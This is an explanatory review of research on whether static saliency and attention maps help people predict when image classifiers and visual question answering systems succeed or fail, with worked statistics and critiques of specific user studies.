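# Can people learn what an AI system is good at from static explanations?

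## Static explanations, salience maps and the claim made for them

A static explanation is a fixed display that shows what a machine-learning system relied on for one input. For systems that work on pictures, it is usually a salience map (often written "saliency map"), a heat map laid over the image with warm colours marking the parts that counted most for the output. People who build and fund such systems have hoped that users who study these displays will learn when to rely on the system and when to check it. The best-documented experiments on whether users learn this date from 2017 to 2022 and used far weaker systems than today's.

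Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) give a typical case in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. A system that answers questions about photographs receives a picture of a dump truck and the question "What kind of truck is this?" It answers "pickup", with a heat map that covers the truck. Viewers who know trucks can see that the answer is wrong, but others see a sensible map and have little reason to doubt the answer. The map gives both groups some reason to think that the system tends to find the vehicle in a picture, but they can't learn from it whether the system can tell a dump truck from a pickup, as the question required.

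The ambitions for explanations go well beyond that modest inference. DARPA (2025), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has posted slides about its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. The slides contrast a user of an ordinary system, who asks "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?", with a user of an explainable system, who can say "I know when you succeed" and "I know when you fail". They cover explanations of every kind, but the programme later funded the truck study, and advocates of heat maps have made much the same promise. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) summarises the advocates' claims that both novices and experts can read the maps easily, and that the maps help them detect unexpected behaviour and develop appropriate trust.

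### Two tasks and three ways of making a map

Most of the research concerns two tasks. In image classification, a system assigns a picture to one or more classes from a list its builders fixed in advance. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score, or all classes that score above a threshold. In visual question answering (VQA), the system receives a picture and a written question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and must answer it.

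Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the second task and built a dataset of some 760,000 questions about 204,721 photographs and 50,000 drawn scenes. They asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but any person could answer by looking, and then had ten other people answer each one. A system's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, two thirds of a mark if two did, and a third if one did, so an answer counts as fully right when it agrees with several people. Nearly nine in ten of the human answers were a single word, so the VQA systems of those years treated the task as classification, choosing from a long list of answers. The truck system chooses among 3,129, including "pickup". Because the task is treated as classification, methods that draw maps for image classifiers also work for VQA with little change.

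One way to draw a map is to use attention weights, which a network computes on the way to its answer and which set how much each piece of the input contributes to the next stage. The truck system cuts its input into 115 pieces: 49 cells of a 7-by-7 grid over the image, 36 objects found by a detector, and 30 slots for the words of the question. In each of four layers it computes twelve tables of weights (one per "head") between all these pieces. Ray and colleagues took the last layer, averaged the weights that fell on the 49 image cells, and coloured the grid to match. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), which uses a very similar design, calls such a map a causal explanation because attention is a step in the inference and not something worked out afterwards. Attention is such a step, but an average over twelve heads hides what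 any single head did, and a weight shows where information came from but not what the later stages did with it.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, needs no attention weights and works backwards from the score of one answer. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The method computes the gradient of the score $y^c$ for answer $c$ with respect to every cell of each grid $A^k$, that is, how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose a little. It averages these gradients over the grid's $Z$ cells to get one weight per grid, and then adds the grids together by weight:

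$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only regions that favour the answer stay visible. The user can choose any answer as $c$, and can therefore draw a plausible map for an answer that the system did not give. For example, if a photograph shows a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and the question is about its colour, the map for "red" falls on the body and the map for "yellow" falls on the cap.

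Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also starts from the output score but shares it out. The output unit's relevance is the score itself. Each unit $k$ then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each had contributed (its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$):

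$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a unit has relevance 10 and two inputs that contributed 6 and −1. The inputs receive 12 and −2, which add up to 10. Repeating this down to the pixels gives each pixel a positive number (evidence for the class) or a negative one (evidence against it), and the total at every layer equals the original score. Bach and colleagues point out that several sharing rules conserve this total and can produce different maps of the same decision.

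### What a fixed map of one output leaves out

Each of these maps concerns a single output. A user deciding whether to rely on a system wants to know about the system as a whole, for instance that the better of Alipour and colleagues' two systems gets 88% of questions about actions right but only 60% of questions that ask for a count. No single map shows this, so the viewer has to work it out from many maps. Alipour and colleagues warn that case-by-case reasoning "does not automatically produce a higher view of competency".

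People can sometimes work out a correct general rule about where a system fails from single maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had learned to rely on gender, and it was misclassifying female doctors and male nurses. In its training data, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. But the researchers had built the network themselves and could count the men and women in its training data.

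The same researchers showed 54 crowd workers pairs of maps from two classifiers, one more accurate than the other, using only pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour the better classifier, the workers' ratings averaged 1.27 with the sharper version of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older kind of map. Because the classifiers' answers were identical, only the maps could have influenced the ratings, so the maps do carry some information about competence. But the workers compared two systems on cases where neither failed, and they didn't have to say which of one system's answers were wrong.

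A static display also doesn't let viewers probe the model by altering the input and watching the output. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, asked a multimodal language model (one that also takes images) what type of bird a photograph showed. It answered "white". As the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the probability of the correct answer, "egret", rose. They then ran the same test at scale, on questions about written text in pictures. Where the text filled less than half a percent of the image, adding an enlarged crop of it raised the accuracy of BLIP-2, an open model, from 12% to 56%, and that of GPT-4o from 66% to 76%. Users would want to know that these models fail when the decisive detail is small, and a heat map that highlighted the right place would not reveal this. The researchers knew where each answer was when they made the crops, so the experiment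 illustrates what probing can uncover but doesn't show how much ordinary users would learn from it.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using static salience maps to teach people what a system is good at depends on four assumptions, however we measure their knowledge.

1. Maps look different when the system is right and when it is wrong.
2. People notice the difference and read it correctly.
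3. What they learn transfers to new cases.
4. They learn more than they would from watching the system's results alone.

The dump truck is not an isolated case of a wrong answer with a normal-looking map. Ray and colleagues measured how well their system's attention maps matched the places where people look when they answer the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the system was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four newer open multimodal models, which put about as much attention on the correct region when they answered wrongly as when they answered rightly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes vision-language models that pick out the right evidence in their deeper layers and then fail to use it. Errors can also arise after the system has located the object. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*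 (2025), which presents a newer map method, includes cases where the model finds the object but lacks the knowledge to name it. *InCue* (2026) reports cases where associations learned from language, such as fire hydrants being red, override the picture.

Other evidence does link attention in the right place to correct answers. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that, among models of the same series, those with more attention on the target region answer better, and that accuracy drops when experimenters weaken the attention on that region. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, attention on the correct option correlated with right answers at 0.34. These findings are consistent with the others if attention in the right place is necessary for a good answer but not enough for one. Even in the quarter of the *Mind's Eye* cases with the most attention on the correct option, the models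 got only 35.7% right, so a viewer who took a well-placed map as a sign of success would have been wrong nearly two times in three.

Even if the maps do differ, people still have to see the difference, and they can't see a gap of 0.01 in an average correlation by looking at one picture. Ray and colleagues also found that viewers expect a right answer when the heat lies on the relevant part of the image, which is why the truck map misleads them. The researchers therefore proposed a second map, showing error-prone regions. A map can also support two opposite readings. Alqaraawi and colleagues show a photograph of a train that a classifier labelled correctly, with the heat on the rails beneath it. One viewer may take this as a mistake and distrust the label. Another may infer that the classifier recognises trains by their rails, and so expect it to see trains wherever there are rail-like lines.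 The second viewer has the better theory, because in another picture from the study the classifier reported a train that wasn't there, and the heat lay on something like a rail.

That viewer must now predict whether the classifier will miss a train in a new photograph, shown without a map, where the rails are half hidden. The earlier maps marked the rails as important but did not show how much they would matter in other images. Alqaraawi and colleagues ask whether the score would fall by a factor of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 if a feature were absent. Features also appear at different sizes and angles, and they combine in non-linear ways. Contrast and brightness help decide the outcome too, but a heat map cannot show them because they are properties of the whole image and it can only colour regions. Viewers who have learned to attend to the coloured regions may even give these properties too little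 weight.

Testing whether maps help requires a comparison group that sees the system's results without them, because people can learn from the results alone. A person who watches a system miscount bicycles, then chairs, then slices of pizza will conclude, without any map, that it counts badly. Alipour and colleagues therefore showed both groups the system's top five answers with their probabilities, and showed only one group the attention maps. Many studies lack such a comparison group. Alqaraawi and colleagues criticize two early experiments on text classifiers for this. Those experiments used LIME, a popular method that perturbs parts of an input and records how the output changes. A recent, careful study has the same gap. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had 166 participants estimate a classifier's accuracy from Grad-CAM, LIME or a third kind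 of map, and the Grad-CAM group's estimates were closest. Since every participant saw maps of some kind, the study can rank the three methods but can't establish that any of them is better than no map.

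## What counts as knowing a system's competence

Kares and colleagues asked people how often a classifier would be right. Other researchers ask for something different and still describe the result as "understanding" the system or having a good "mental model" of it. Five measures recur:

- Success prediction: the person looks at one case and says whether the system will get it right.
- Output prediction: the person looks at one case and says what the system will answer.
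- Competence ranking: the person orders kinds of task by how well the system does on them, for instance questions about actions above questions that ask for a count.
- An estimate of overall accuracy: the person says what percentage of cases the system gets right, either on everything or on one class of picture.
- Ratings: the person says, usually on a five-point or seven-point scale, how competent, trustworthy or predictable the system seems.

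Researchers can check a person's prediction, ranking or estimate against what the system did, but not a rating, because a rating only records how the system seems to that person.

People can do well on one measure and badly on another. Someone who has read that a system is right 70% of the time can estimate its accuracy correctly without knowing which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction about language models' confidence in their own answers, which can match the average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. Someone else may correctly rank action questions above counting questions but believe that the system gets 50% of the action questions and 10% of the counting questions right. The true figures were 88% and 60% for the better of Alipour and colleagues' systems. People can also find a system highly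 predictable but predict it badly, as some participants did in a 2026 experiment with a text classifier.

### Predicting the answer and predicting success

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested both kinds of prediction on the same VQA system. In failure prediction, crowd workers saw a picture and a question and said whether the system would answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, they chose the exact answer they thought it would give. The tasks differ because someone who predicts the system's answer can tell whether it will be right only if they know the correct answer.

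For example, the system often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. A worker who has spotted this pattern can predict the answer well, but can't say whether "no" will be right if the picture is too murky to show whether it is raining. Likewise, someone who saw the dump truck could learn to expect "pickup" without knowing it is a mistake.

A worker who can predict whether the system will be right can't always predict its output, either. A worker who knows the correct answer can predict the output when they expect the system to be right. If they expect it to be wrong, they can do so only if there are just two possible answers, and this system had 1,000. So predicting the output and predicting whether it is correct are the same task when the system chooses between two answers and the person knows which one is correct.

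Sometimes no correct answer exists. For the output task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired their questions with random pictures, and they cite an earlier finding that the question is irrelevant to the picture in about 79% of such pairs. One question was "What color is the umbrella?", and the system names a colour even when the picture contains no umbrella. Predicting that colour takes knowledge of how the system behaves, but there is no success or failure to predict.

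Scores on the two tasks also have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. On success prediction, a worker who always said "right" without looking at the pictures would have scored 58.3%. Untrained workers scored 62.7%, only about four points higher. On output prediction, untrained workers scored 21.3%. Always giving the system's most common answer ("no") would have scored 13.4%, and giving its most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. An earlier version of the study, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), reports that on a short success-prediction test, a VQA researcher scored 80% and a computer-vision researcher from outside VQA scored 60%. If the system was also right about 58% of the time on that test, the second researcher did barely better than someone who always says "right".

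### Base rate, discrimination and response bias

A score for predicting a system's successes means little without the base rate, which is the share of test cases the system gets right. Suppose a system is right on 70 of 100 cases. Person A predicts "right" every time and scores 70%. Person B predicts "right" for 50 of the 70 successes and 10 of the 30 failures, so B judges 50 successes and 20 failures correctly and also scores 70%. But A never catches an error, whereas B catches 20 of the 30 and wrongly doubts 20 correct answers.

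Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that the percentage combines. Discrimination is how well a person tells the system's successes from its failures. Response bias is a tendency to answer "right" (or "wrong") regardless of the case. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for errors.

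The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of successes on which the person says "right", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of failures on which the person says "right". For B, $H = 50/70 = 0.71$ and $F = 10/30 = 0.33$. The measure of discrimination is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has this proportion of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below zero, so $z(0.5) = 0$. B's rates give $z(0.71) = 0.57$ and $z(0.33) = -0.43$, so $d'$ is 1.0.

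The theory assumes that each case gives the person a weaker or stronger impression that the system will succeed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the impressions from successes and from failures form two overlapping bell curves, and that $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When $d'$ is zero, the curves coincide and the person can't tell successes from failures. With a $d'$ of 1.0, B would pick out the success from a pair of one success and one failure about 76% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts language models' own confidence signals at 70% to 85% on the same statistic for realistic factual questions, so B does about as well as some of those signals.

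Person A's hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the usual remedy, which is to replace a rate of 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. If $n$ is 100 for both rates, A's $d'$ is zero, as it should be. If $n$ is 70 for the hit rate and 30 for the false-alarm rate, A's $d'$ is 0.3, entirely because of the correction. A small positive $d'$ from someone who nearly always says "right" is therefore weak evidence of discrimination.

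Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also give the usual formula for response bias:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A negative value means the person leans towards "right". B's value is −0.07, which is nearly neutral. Suppose B learns that the system is right 70% of the time and starts saying "right" more often, on 64 of the successes and 19 of the failures.

| | "Right" on successes (of 70) | "Right" on failures (of 30) | Score | $d'$ | $c$ |
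|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 | strongly towards "right" |
| Person B | 50 | 10 | 70% | 1.0 | −0.07 |
| Person B, after learning the base rate | 64 | 19 | 75% | 1.0 | −0.85 |

B's score has risen by five points, but B is no better at telling which answers are wrong and now catches only 11 of the 30 errors. If a study reported only the percentages, this would look like an improvement in success prediction. People may well predict "right" too often, because they tend to overrate these systems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants generally overestimated language models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

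Benk and Miller found a change in bias of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. A "hit" meant spotting a theme that was there, so the study measured judgements about the puzzle, not about the AI. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say "yes" than people who worked alone ($c$ was 0.19 lower), and those who also received an explanation needed even less ($c$ was 0.34 lower than for people who worked alone). Neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly. But each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in discrimination.

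Competence ranking alone can also produce a respectable $d'$. Suppose Alipour and colleagues' better system gets 88 of 100 action questions and 60 of 100 counting questions right. Someone who says "right" to every action question and "wrong" to every counting question has a $d'$ of about 1.0, the same as B, but can't tell a good count from a bad one. This person also predicts only 64% of the outcomes correctly, while always saying "right" would get 74%. A study has to hold the kind of question constant to find out whether people have learned more than which kinds are hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this by giving each worker a single question, repeated over 100 pictures.

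### One experiment, three verdicts

Kares and colleagues collected ratings, estimates and success predictions in the same experiment, and also scored the maps mathematically, without human judges. The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels and lets only positive ones through, so its maps tend to highlight the edges of the important features. The participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw only one kind of map. The classifier was ResNet-50, a network from 2016.

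Each participant worked through 12 classes of pictures. For each class, they saw three pictures with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class the classifier gets right, and then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. At the end, they rated how satisfied they were with the maps and how much they trusted the maps and the classifier.

The ratings of the three methods did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM's users performed best. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. When predicting whether the classifier would succeed on a single picture, they were wrong 37% of the time, compared with 39% for Guided Backpropagation and 40% for LIME, and only the difference from LIME was significant. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven mathematical metrics, Grad-CAM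 on two and LIME on one. One of Guided Backpropagation's four measures how far the classifier's confidence falls as pixels are blacked out in order of importance. Another measures how much of the highlighting lies inside a box around the object.

Developers would like such metrics to replace user studies, which are slow and expensive. Kares and colleagues therefore checked whether people estimated accuracy better from maps with better scores. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, people did estimate accuracy better when the highlighting stayed inside the box. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, they also did better with maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, which is supposed to be a fault. These associations rest on only 12 classes of picture, so a few unusual classes could have produced them.

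Grad-CAM's lead has other possible explanations. Its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind LIME's maps and absent behind Guided Backpropagation's. All participants also saw the original picture above the map, however. Participants also read in the instructions that a classifier is probably working well if the map highlights the distinctive features of the object, and a comprehension question tested whether they understood that highlighting on the background is a bad sign. The study therefore partly measured how well this rule works with each kind of map, rather than what people would conclude by themselves. After the instructions and two practice trials, 96% of participants agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps.

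The paper describes the error rates of 37% to 40% as "only slightly above chance level", which treats chance as 50%. It does not report what share of the test pictures the classifier got right. If the figure was 70%, someone who always said "right" would have been wrong 30% of the time, less often than any of the three groups. Without the base rate and separate hit and false-alarm rates, the study can't establish whether any group could tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, or whether Grad-CAM's users were just more inclined to say "right".

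### Feeling able to predict a system

Ratings of trust and satisfaction don't track how well users can predict a system, perhaps because they measure something quite different. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a questionnaire about something closer to prediction, which is how far users feel able to predict what a system will do. They asked 40 crowd workers what it means to understand an AI system or to feel able to predict one, and then wrote 60 candidate statements. They used reviews by six experts and interviews with 25 more crowd workers to cut these to 12. Another 200 people used the 12 to rate a fictional classifier that sorts coloured shapes into class A or class B, and the researchers then kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

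The six statements cover three aspects of predictability: having seen enough of the system's answers, the system behaving consistently, and being able to predict it overall. People hardly distinguished between the three, with scores correlating at about 0.9, which supports using a simple average of all six statements. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.96. To test whether the scale measures what it should, the researchers made five versions of the shape classifier, with more or fewer examples and more or less randomness. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly. So in this artificial setting, how predictable the system felt did depend on how predictable it was.

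A second experiment, with another 200 people, used a working classifier that decides whether a restaurant review is positive by adding up scores for its words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as labelling "I do not like it!" negative but "I don't like it!" positive. Participants studied 20 examples and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new sentences. It got half of these wrong, so someone who always expected the correct label would score 50%. Because there are only two outputs and any reader can tell whether a review is favourable, predicting the classifier's output also means predicting whether it will be right. This isn't true of the shape classifier, which can't be wrong because its labels, A and B, have no meaning.

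In this more realistic setting, people's ratings of how well they could predict the system had a correlation of only 0.05 with their number of correct predictions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues did find a link in a statistical model that adjusted for other ratings, time taken and the experimental conditions. In that model, people who felt more able to predict the system were moderately better at it, while people who trusted it more were worse. But the two ratings tended to rise together (they correlated at 0.56), so the link holds only between people who trusted the system equally. A researcher can't tell from the six answers alone who predicts well.

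The way the system presented its reasons also affected people's feelings and performance differently. People who saw the importance of each word as a heat map rated the system as more predictable, but trusted it less, than people who saw the same values as a bar chart. The form of explanation had no significant effect on how well they predicted. Random noise in the word scores made people's predictions worse without lowering their ratings, though with only 25 people at each of the two noise levels, the study could have missed a small fall in the ratings.

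Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for knowledge of the classifier. With coloured shapes, they had no such reading to rely on. If that is right, ratings of VQA systems need particular caution, because viewers can usually answer the question about the picture themselves.

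## Learning which kinds of question a system answers well

In 2020, Alipour and colleagues used competence rankings to test whether attention maps help people learn what a VQA system is good at. Their study is still the most direct test. People who saw the maps ended with better rankings than people who didn't, and the difference was large for one of the two systems. But each group had only ten people, and the design doesn't rule out causes that have little to do with the maps.

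### Forty people, two systems, four kinds of question

SVQA, the weaker system, follows a 2017 design. It assigns weights to the cells of a 14-by-14 grid over the image and chooses among 3,000 answers. SOBERT has nearly the same design as the system that misidentified the dump truck as a pickup, including the object detector and the coarser grid. SVQA's maps look scattered, while SOBERT's are smoother and tend to cover whole objects.

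The researchers took questions from a standard VQA dataset and sorted them into four types, mostly by matching words. Both systems do best on actions and worst on counting.

| Type | Example | SVQA accuracy | SOBERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Is the animal sitting or standing?" | 81.2% | 88.4% |
| Attribute | "What color is the cat?" | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Object | "What is on the shelf?" | 64.5% | 71.8% |
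| Count | "How many zebras on there?" | 45.8% | 60.1% |

The participants knew little about AI and took part in person. Each saw only one system, with or without maps, making four groups of ten. They went through 100 questions in 25 blocks of four, with one question of each type per block, in random order. Everyone saw the system's top five answers, their probabilities and an overall confidence value. The map groups first saw the attention map and rated how much it helped them understand the system's performance on that question. After each block, everyone ranked the four questions by how well the system seemed to understand them. The researchers then correlated these rankings with the true order of the four types.

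| System | Maps | Correlation in the last blocks | Steepest learning rate (correlation per block) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA | No | 0.757 | 0.0105 |
| SVQA | Yes | 0.805 | 0.0769 |
| SOBERT | No | 0.611 | 0.0253 |
| SOBERT | Yes | 0.921 | 0.0468 |

A t-test comparing the groups with and without maps gave a p-value of 0.07 for SVQA and $3.7 \times 10^{-8}$ for SOBERT.

### What a correlation over four items means

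The paper doesn't name its correlation coefficient. Since it compares two rankings, the natural candidate is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the gap between the place a person gave to type $i$ and its true place, and $n$ is the number of types. With four types, the correlation is one minus a tenth of the sum of the squared gaps. If a person swaps two neighbours, say object and attribute, each is one place off, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, the highest score a single ranking can get below 1. Random guesses average zero, but one in six scores 0.8 or more, because four of the 24 possible orders do.

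If the coefficient is Spearman's, both SVQA groups ended with about one pair of neighbours swapped per ranking, and the maps improved their rankings by about a quarter of a swap. For SOBERT, the average of 0.611 without maps corresponds to about two separate swaps per ranking. An average of 0.921 would result if six in ten rankings were perfect and the other four had one swap each.

SOBERT's accuracy on action and attribute questions differs by only 1.7 percentage points, but ranking attribute questions above action questions lowers a person's score by 0.2. If the researchers had correlated the rankings with the accuracy percentages themselves, the same mistake would lower the score by only about 0.03. So up to 0.2 of the 0.31 difference between the SOBERT groups could come from how people ordered these two types.

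### The learning curves

To compare how fast people learned, Alipour and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's correlations:

$$c = \alpha e^{-\beta b} + \delta$$

Here $c$ is the correlation after $b$ blocks, $\delta$ is the level that the curve approaches, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it gets there. The curve starts at $\delta + \alpha$, and $\alpha$ is negative when people improve. The slope is then $-\alpha\beta e^{-\beta b}$, which shrinks as $b$ grows, so the "steepest learning rate" is the slope at the start of the fitted curve. For example, with $\alpha = -0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the curve starts at 0.4 and rises at a rate of 0.05 per block at first, but only 0.018 per block after ten blocks. The formula would therefore be a poor fit for a group that made little progress for ten blocks and then improved quickly.

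By this measure, the SVQA group with maps learned seven times as fast as the SVQA group without them, and the SOBERT group with maps learned nearly twice as fast as its counterpart. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. The SVQA group without maps also had less to learn, because it ranked the types fairly well almost from the beginning. Its curve never climbs faster than 0.0105 per block, so it can have risen by at most 0.24 before the last blocks, and to end near 0.757 it must have started above 0.5.

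The fitted ceilings should also be interpreted with caution. The curve levels off at 0.808 for SVQA with maps and at 1.0 for SOBERT with maps. The researchers had capped $\delta$ at 1.0, so the SOBERT fit ended at the limit they set, though the paper presents it as reaching the maximum. The SOBERT group with maps had an average ranking score of 0.921 in the last blocks.

A smooth group curve is also weak evidence of how any one person learned. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites the psychologist William Estes's warning that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. If ten people each suddenly notice that the system can't count, one in the second block, another in the ninth, and so on, the group average rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, describes the same problem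 with averaging over animals, many of which go from novice to expert quickly. Individual curves would show whether the maps helped most people a little or helped two or three people a lot.

### Did the maps cause the improvement?

The paper claims a significant improvement for both systems, but the p-value for one of them is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. SOBERT's tiny p-value is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain what the test compared. Comparing ten people with ten others would give such a small p-value only if the group averages were about four standard deviations apart, with almost no overlap between individuals. The test more likely compared correlations from many blocks. But 25 rankings by the same people aren't independent, and a test that treats them as if they were gives too small a p-value.

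It is also unclear what people were ranking. They ordered four specific questions, but the researchers scored their rankings against the system's overall order of question types, and the two orders can differ. If SOBERT counts the zebras correctly and then mistakes a sitting animal for a standing one, an accurate ranking of that block puts the count question above the action question. This lowers the score, because the overall order is the reverse. Someone who ranked only by which of the four answers were right, breaking ties at random, would average a Spearman correlation of about 0.2 with either system's overall order. All four groups scored much higher, so they probably used more than those four results. They may have sorted the questions by the displayed probabilities, which could well be lower for counts, or formed a view of which types the system answers well.

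Watching the results for longer wouldn't fully explain the scores either. Each person saw only 25 questions of each type, so few that types next to each other in the ranking often come out in the wrong order. A person who kept a perfect tally of SOBERT's right and wrong answers over all 25 blocks would average about 0.82, well below the map group's 0.921. (Both estimates assume that the researchers scored each person's ranking separately. If they averaged the ten rankings first, chance errors would partly cancel and both figures would be higher.) So the map group seems to have had some other source of information.

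One possible source is common sense. A person who has never seen a VQA system might guess that counting zebras is harder than answering "Is the animal sitting or standing?", because that question includes its two likely answers, whereas counting requires the system to find every zebra and count each one once. SVQA and SOBERT have the same order of difficulty, so the experiment can't separate what people learned about one system from what they already believed about such questions. But common sense can't explain why the SOBERT group with maps did so much better than the group without, unless the two groups of ten happened to differ in common sense.

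They may have differed, because the SOBERT group without maps scored oddly low, 0.146 below the SVQA group without maps, although both saw the same kind of display. The near-tie between action and attribute questions could explain some of this gap, and chance differences in who joined each group could explain the rest. The low score matters for the paper's further conclusion that SOBERT's maps teach better than SVQA's. Maps raised scores by 0.310 for SOBERT and 0.048 for SVQA, but more than half of that 0.262 difference comes from the gap between the two groups without maps. If the SOBERT group without maps had scored 0.757, like its SVQA counterpart, SOBERT's gain would have been about half as large.

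The map groups also had an extra task. Before seeing the answer to each of the 100 questions, they judged how much the map helped them understand the system's performance. Being asked to think about performance 100 times could improve a person's rankings whatever the map looked like. A fairer comparison group would have made a similar judgement about the displayed probabilities or a meaningless map.

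Still, the maps themselves could plausibly have helped. Viewers rated 17% of SVQA's maps unhelpful on count questions but only 8% on action questions, and for SOBERT the figures were 7% and 3%. They gave these ratings before they saw the answers, so the maps for count questions probably looked less sensible to them. Maps could therefore reveal a type of question the system answers poorly even if, as Ray and colleagues found, they hardly differ between right and wrong answers overall. But maps could also mislead people. Alipour (2022) notes in his dissertation, *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, that lay users may take a smooth map as a sign of high competence and a scattered one as a sign of low competence. He limited this by showing each person only one system, but people could still compare that system's maps across the four question types.

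After 100 questions, ten people who had studied SOBERT's maps ranked four types of question more accurately than ten people who had seen only answers and probabilities. This fairly narrow result makes it plausible that maps can help people notice where a system is weak. It doesn't show whether they could tell a good count from a bad one, which the same researchers tested in a separate study of case-by-case prediction.

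### Later work on learning strengths and weaknesses

There seems to be no direct replication. The closest later experiment, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), used no explanations but measured more than order. In January 2023, 203 crowd workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions an AI system, or another person, had got right. Two thirds of the workers then saw the true score.

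With this feedback, people adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one with a single general ability, which shows that they learned the AI was better at some topics than others. But for the less accurate AI systems, their topic estimates were still too close together in the final round. After the first round, people had lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating the AI. They also expected an AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics more than another person's, although the researchers had matched the AI and the person on each topic. Rank correlation can't detect this kind of error.

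Other research suggests that people's expectations shape what they learn, so the guessable order in Alipour and colleagues' experiment is a serious limitation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, find that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a language model's right or wrong answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. These predictions followed consistent patterns but could be poor. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

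If people learn a system's weaknesses mainly when they already expect them, they should struggle to learn weaknesses they couldn't guess from common sense. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports such a case. Users worked with an assistant that judged whether blood vessels in a video were stalled or flowing. For some users, the researchers had tuned the assistant to be more reliable on one of the two kinds. Of these 33 users, 21 still thought it made equally many errors on both.

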